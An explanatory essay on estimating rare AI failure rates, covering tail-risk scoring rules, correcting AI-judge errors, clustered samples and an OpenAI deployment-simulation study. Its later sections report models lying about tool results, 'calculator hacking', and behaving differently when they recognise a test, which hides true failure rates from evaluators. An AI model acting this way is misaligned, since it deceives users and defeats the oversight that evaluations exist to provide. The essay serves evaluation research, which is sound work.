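A company with two forecasts of its worst losses can compare them once the outcomes arrive by using a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty based on what happened. A rule suits a quantity if the average penalty is lowest only when the forecast equals the quantity's true value. Squared error suits the mean. For the 99th percentile, one suitable rule adds 99 penalty points for every unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and 1 point for every unit by which it falls short.

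No scoring rule gives the true expected shortfall the lowest average penalty for every distribution. If one did, two distributions with the same expected shortfall t would both have their lowest average penalty at t. The average penalty under a mixture of the two is the same mixture of their averages, so it would also be lowest at t, and the mixture's expected shortfall would have to be t. But mixing can change expected shortfall. Suppose one chatbot causes a loss of 10 in every conversation, and another causes a loss of 20 in 5% of conversations and none in the rest. The average loss over the worst 10% of conversations is 10 for both. If each chatbot handles half the conversations, 2.5% have a loss of 20 and 50% have a loss of 10, so the average over the worst 10% is 12.5.

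Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a rule does exist for the quantile and the shortfall together. For a forecast quantile c, a positive forecast shortfall e and an outcome y, one such rule is

(c + (y − c)₊/a)/e + ln e

The expression in the first brackets is the formula that defines shortfall as a minimum, so for any e the average penalty is lowest when c is the true quantile. The average is then (true shortfall)/e + ln e, which is lowest when e is the true shortfall. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that this penalty can only compare pairs of quantile and shortfall forecasts. A forecaster with the better shortfall forecast can score worse overall because of a poor quantile forecast.

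Tail shape cannot be scored properly even when a second number is forecast with it. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, studied quantities whose value for a mixture of two distributions is always the larger of the two distributions' values. Tail shape is one, since the heavier tail eventually dominates however small its share. Suppose a light-tailed distribution has shape 0 and a heavy-tailed one has shape 0.5. A suitable rule must prefer the forecast 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second. As the heavy-tailed share of the mixture rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the two average penalties changes linearly, so the forecasts tie at some share in between. But the true shape of every such mixture is 0.5, so a suitable rule must prefer 0.5 and cannot allow a tie. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that, under mild conditions, no finite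 set of additional forecasts solves the problem.

Scoring a forecast of the whole distribution doesn't help either. Suppose the true distribution has tail shape 0, and a forecast matches it except for moving one billionth of the probability to a power-law tail with shape 0.5. The forecast's tail shape is then 0.5 instead of 0, but its average logarithmic score (−ln of the probability density given to the outcome) is at most about a billionth of a nat worse than the true distribution's. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns users of AI forecasting models that close average scores need not mean similar tails. The company can score forecasts of how often losses will exceed a threshold named in advance, if the data contain enough losses above it.

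## Errors that more samples do not remove

The calculations so far mostly assume that the judge is always right, that the draws are independent and that the test conversations resemble real use. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a larger sample can make an estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

### Judge error

Suppose an AI judge checks 10 million of the company's conversations for lethal-dose replies. With p at 1 in 100,000, about 100 conversations contain one. The judge catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean conversations, which adds about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. The flagged share is 101 in 100,000, with an exact 95% interval of about 99 to 103 in 100,000. As an estimate of p, this share is about 100 times too high, even though the interval extends only about 2% on either side of it.

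Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. They show that when violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed violations do. A labeler that misses 10% of violations lowers the estimate by 10%, but a false-positive rate equal to the true violation rate roughly doubles it.

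The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of clean conversations it flags. The flagged share q has two parts:

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example, q is 0.00100999, f is 0.001 and s is 1, so the formula returns exactly 1 in 100,000. But it subtracts f from q, and the two are nearly equal. If the company measured f as 0.99 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its estimate of p would double. If it measured 1.02 in 1,000, the estimate would be negative.

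To know p to within 10%, the company must know f to within 1 in a million. People must therefore label M clean conversations, so that the company can see how many of them the judge flags. The standard error of f is then about √(f/M), and setting it to 1 in a million gives

M = 0.001/(0.000001)² = 1 billion

The company would also need the judge to check billions of conversations, because q has the same kind of sampling error. In general, M is 100 · f/p². Counting failures by hand to the same precision takes 100/p labels, which is 10 million here. Correcting the judge therefore takes f/p times as much human work as not using it, or 100 times as much in this case.

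Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a corrected judge beats hand labelling. For a rare failure and a judge that misses nothing, their condition reduces to the judge's false-positive rate f being smaller than the failure rate p. Even on a chatbot comparison benchmark, where the outcome is not rare, none of the seven AI judges they tested met the full condition, though one did on an easier benchmark.

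Prediction-powered inference is the main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction. It takes the judge's raw rate and subtracts the average gap between the judge's labels and human labels on a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that its variance in large samples is always smaller than that of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Here the variances differ by only about 0.2%, because nearly all the uncertainty in both methods comes from false alarms. A tuned version gives the judge's labels the weight that minimizes variance. That weight is about 1% here, so the result is almost the same as using the human labels alone.

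The table gives the number of conversations that people must label to reach a relative standard error of 10%, if the company can run the judge on as many conversations as it likes.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Count failures by hand | 10 million |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1 billion |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 billion |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 9.9 million |
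| Review every flag from 10 million conversations | 10,100 |

### Reviewing flags and missing failures

Reviewing every flag is by far the least work. It removes the false alarms and leaves about 100 confirmed failures. Reviewers' mistakes also matter less at this stage, because 1 flag in 100 is a real failure, compared with 1 conversation in 100,000. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000 false alarms, they add about 10 false failures to the 100 real ones.

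Reviewing flagged conversations measures s · p, the judge's sensitivity times the failure rate, rather than p alone. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the estimate is 40% too low, and reviewing the flags does not reveal the error. Missed failures would make up about 4 in a million unflagged conversations, so people could read 100,000 of those and still have a 67% chance of finding none. The company can instead test the judge on known failures, but only if it found them without the judge, because testing on failures the judge had flagged would suggest a sensitivity of 100%.

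*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for pregnancy and fetal harm. Reviewers read every report that the final stage marked as positive or borderline. To measure the classifier's error rates, the researchers also sampled the reports that the first stage had picked out, took more from those the classifier was least certain about, and reweighted the results. They note that at a prevalence near 1 in 1,000, a corrected count is meaningless unless the classifier almost never raises a false alarm. Because the sample came only from reports the first stage picked out, it cannot show what that stage missed.

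A check can miss most of the cases it should catch. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. The automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. If a check never flags anything, s and f are both zero and the correction becomes 0/0.

The AI judge had often flagged the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass-or-fail check did not use these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Sensitivity therefore has to be measured for the whole pipeline, including what happens to the judge's output.

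### Recent methods for AI judges

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. A version that also lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and helped most when labels were few. At best, this is equivalent to having about 40% more labels, which is useful for common failures but far short of the factor of 100 above.

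Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a failure rate is below a limit. They calculate the share of replies the judge would flag at that limit, then make the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Even in an illustration with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged replies, the practical methods performed much worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 and the judge above, the test would have to distinguish a flagged share of 101 in 100,000 from one of 100 in 100,000.

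Testers comparing two models often measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and reuse them for the other's, but a judge's error rates can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 − f. This measure is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing the error rates in this case produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

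When failures are rare, even a tiny difference in a judge's false-positive rate matters. If a judge wrongly flags 1.0 in 1,000 clean replies from the old chatbot and 1.1 in 1,000 from the new one, perhaps because the new one writes longer refusals, the new chatbot seems to fail an extra 10 times per 100,000 conversations, which is ten times the true failure rate.

### Dependent samples

Suppose the company's 10,000 test conversations come from 500 users, with 20 conversations each, and the outcomes of any two conversations by the same user have a correlation ρ of 0.3. Each outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with variance v. The total number of failures among one user's m conversations has variance

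m · v + m(m − 1) · ρ · v = m · v · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first term comes from the individual conversations and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. If the conversations were independent, the variance would be m · v. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, the same correction that applied to repeated runs of one input. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 conversations give an estimate about as precise as 10,000/6.7, or about 1,500, independent ones would.

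Some users might habitually phrase dose questions in a way that confuses the chatbot, so failures would cluster by user. If the test finds 100 failures, they would then be about as informative as 15 independent ones, and the relative standard error would be 26% instead of 10%.

The estimate is still right on average, but it is noisier than it looks. More conversations with the same 500 users would barely help, so the company needs conversations from more users. As the number of conversations per user grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 500/0.3, or about 1,667.

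*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI systems name in their answers, uses 120 prompts with 20 answers each. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. This correction, called the design effect, applies to comparisons between groups of prompts but not between models. Every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancel when models are compared, and applying the design effect would make the confidence interval too wide.

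Asking a judge the same question repeatedly has the same limit, because averaging the answers reduces random variation but leaves any mistake the judge makes consistently. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of one item on a benchmark for checking answers. At those correlations, ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

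A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, but the company can count users instead of conversations. If none of 500 randomly chosen users had a failure, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the share of users with any failure in 20 conversations. The failure rate per conversation, p, cannot be higher than that share, so the same bound applies to it whatever ρ is. This bound is twenty times the 3 in 10,000 that independent conversations would give.

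In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found in simulations that when a sample contains failures, accurate intervals need both an effective sample size and degrees of freedom that reflect the clustering. The degrees of freedom set how wide the interval must be when data are few.

### A test that differs from use

The most detailed public check of how well test conversations match real use is the July 2026 study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who call their method deployment simulation:

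1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, using an automated audit.
4. Fix a judge for each kind of misbehaviour (here a GPT-5 model with a set prompt) and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
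5. After release, run the same judges on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

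The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results. Over three releases this gave 60 forecasts, most within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time.

The simulation was compared with two baselines. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For behaviours that both methods covered and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. The other baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

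The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. They revised the forecasts after its release, when they improved the simulation, but before they looked at the results.

The data did not support the first hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the unchanged-rate baseline. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but worse on average (p = 0.66 for the registered test). Many rates had hardly changed, so the old rate was a good forecast. The simulation was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

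The second hypothesis was that it would predict rates better than the Challenging Prompts, and it did for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in that baseline after seeing the results.

The third was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at or above the audit's detection limit of about 0.003%. The audit found none.

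The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Simulation's forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

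In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate of this behavior was forecast to fall sharply but tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Sampling noise cannot explain a gap this large, because at the true rate, 100,000 independent replies would contain about 35 cases, give or take 6, and a count of 2 would be practically impossible.

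To find out where such errors come from, the researchers split each one in two. Call the forecast F, the measured rate after release R, and let S be the rate when the new model is simulated on its own real conversations. Then

F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

The first factor is input shift, since only the source of the conversations changes. The second is environment error, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same and only the simulated setting differs from the live one. The two can go in opposite directions and partly cancel. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. If the simulated setting had matched the live one perfectly, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the environment error was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves users, which they have since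 fixed.

Tool responses are harder to simulate because they may depend on files and websites that have since changed. For OpenAI's internal coding agent, the team had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated session as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

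### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated ones and a set of traditional tests, including tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks. They measured three signs of recognition:

| Sign of recognition | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
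|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model identifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model says in its reasoning that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The 5.38% seems to come largely from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

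The effect on a measured failure rate depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of the test conversations and never fails in those. The measured rate is then (1 − a) · p, where p is the true failure rate. At a = 76% the measured rate is about a quarter of the true rate, and at a = 99% it is a hundredth. Larger tests of the same kind converge on the same wrong value. If the model instead plays along with an artificial scenario, the measured rate is too high.

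The study's monitors judged that recognising a test influenced the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations, but the study does not measure how much this changed the misbehaviour rates. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, every result depends on that strategy, and combining many tests cannot recover information that the strategy hides.

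### Telling these errors from sampling noise

Larger samples reduce sampling noise, but the tester can detect the other errors only by changing one part of the measurement and keeping the rest the same.

| Comparison | Kept the same | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Same replies, a second judge or human reviewers | Model and conversations | Judge error |
| Forecast and real use after release | Judge and model | Input shift or environment error |
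| New model's real conversations, simulated and live | Judge, model and inputs | Environment error |
| Simulations from two sources of conversations | Judge, model and environment | Input shift |

The tester has to estimate the noise in a difference correctly before interpreting it. Suppose a judge flags 10 of 10,000 conversations before release and 30 of 10,000 after. If the conversations are independent, the difference of 20 has a standard error of √40, or 6.3, and is clearly real. With the design effect of 6.7 given above, the standard error is 16 and the difference could easily be chance.

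Repeating the measurement after release with the same judge can reveal other errors in a forecast, but not errors the judge makes both times. If the judge raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies both before and after release, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 will match the result even if the true rate is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore report how accurately they predicted what their judges would flag. They say they validated the judges beforehand but that the judges may still be imperfect.

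Having a different judge label the same replies removes sampling noise from the comparison. When the measured rate jumps at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues have the AI judge label the same posts again, and they send the flags that contribute most to the estimate to human experts. They find that in many areas, day-to-day changes come less from sampling error than from the judge's decisions and shifts in topic, which labelling more posts does not resolve. They recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about 10% of the measured rate, and in the lethal-dose example it is 99% of the measured rate.

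Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with different inputs, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which gives a rough indication of how much the choice of conversations matters. Outside testers without access to private data can run the same check. Different wordings of the same request are also worth comparing, since rewording alone can greatly change the probability of failure.

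A second AI judge may share the first one's blind spots, so people should label at least some of the replies. Human labels become more important as models change, because the OpenAI judges often infer intent from a model's written reasoning when checking for deception and similar behaviour. If a later model reasons less openly, the judges will flag fewer cases even if its behaviour is no better, and running the same judges again after release would seem to confirm the lower rate.
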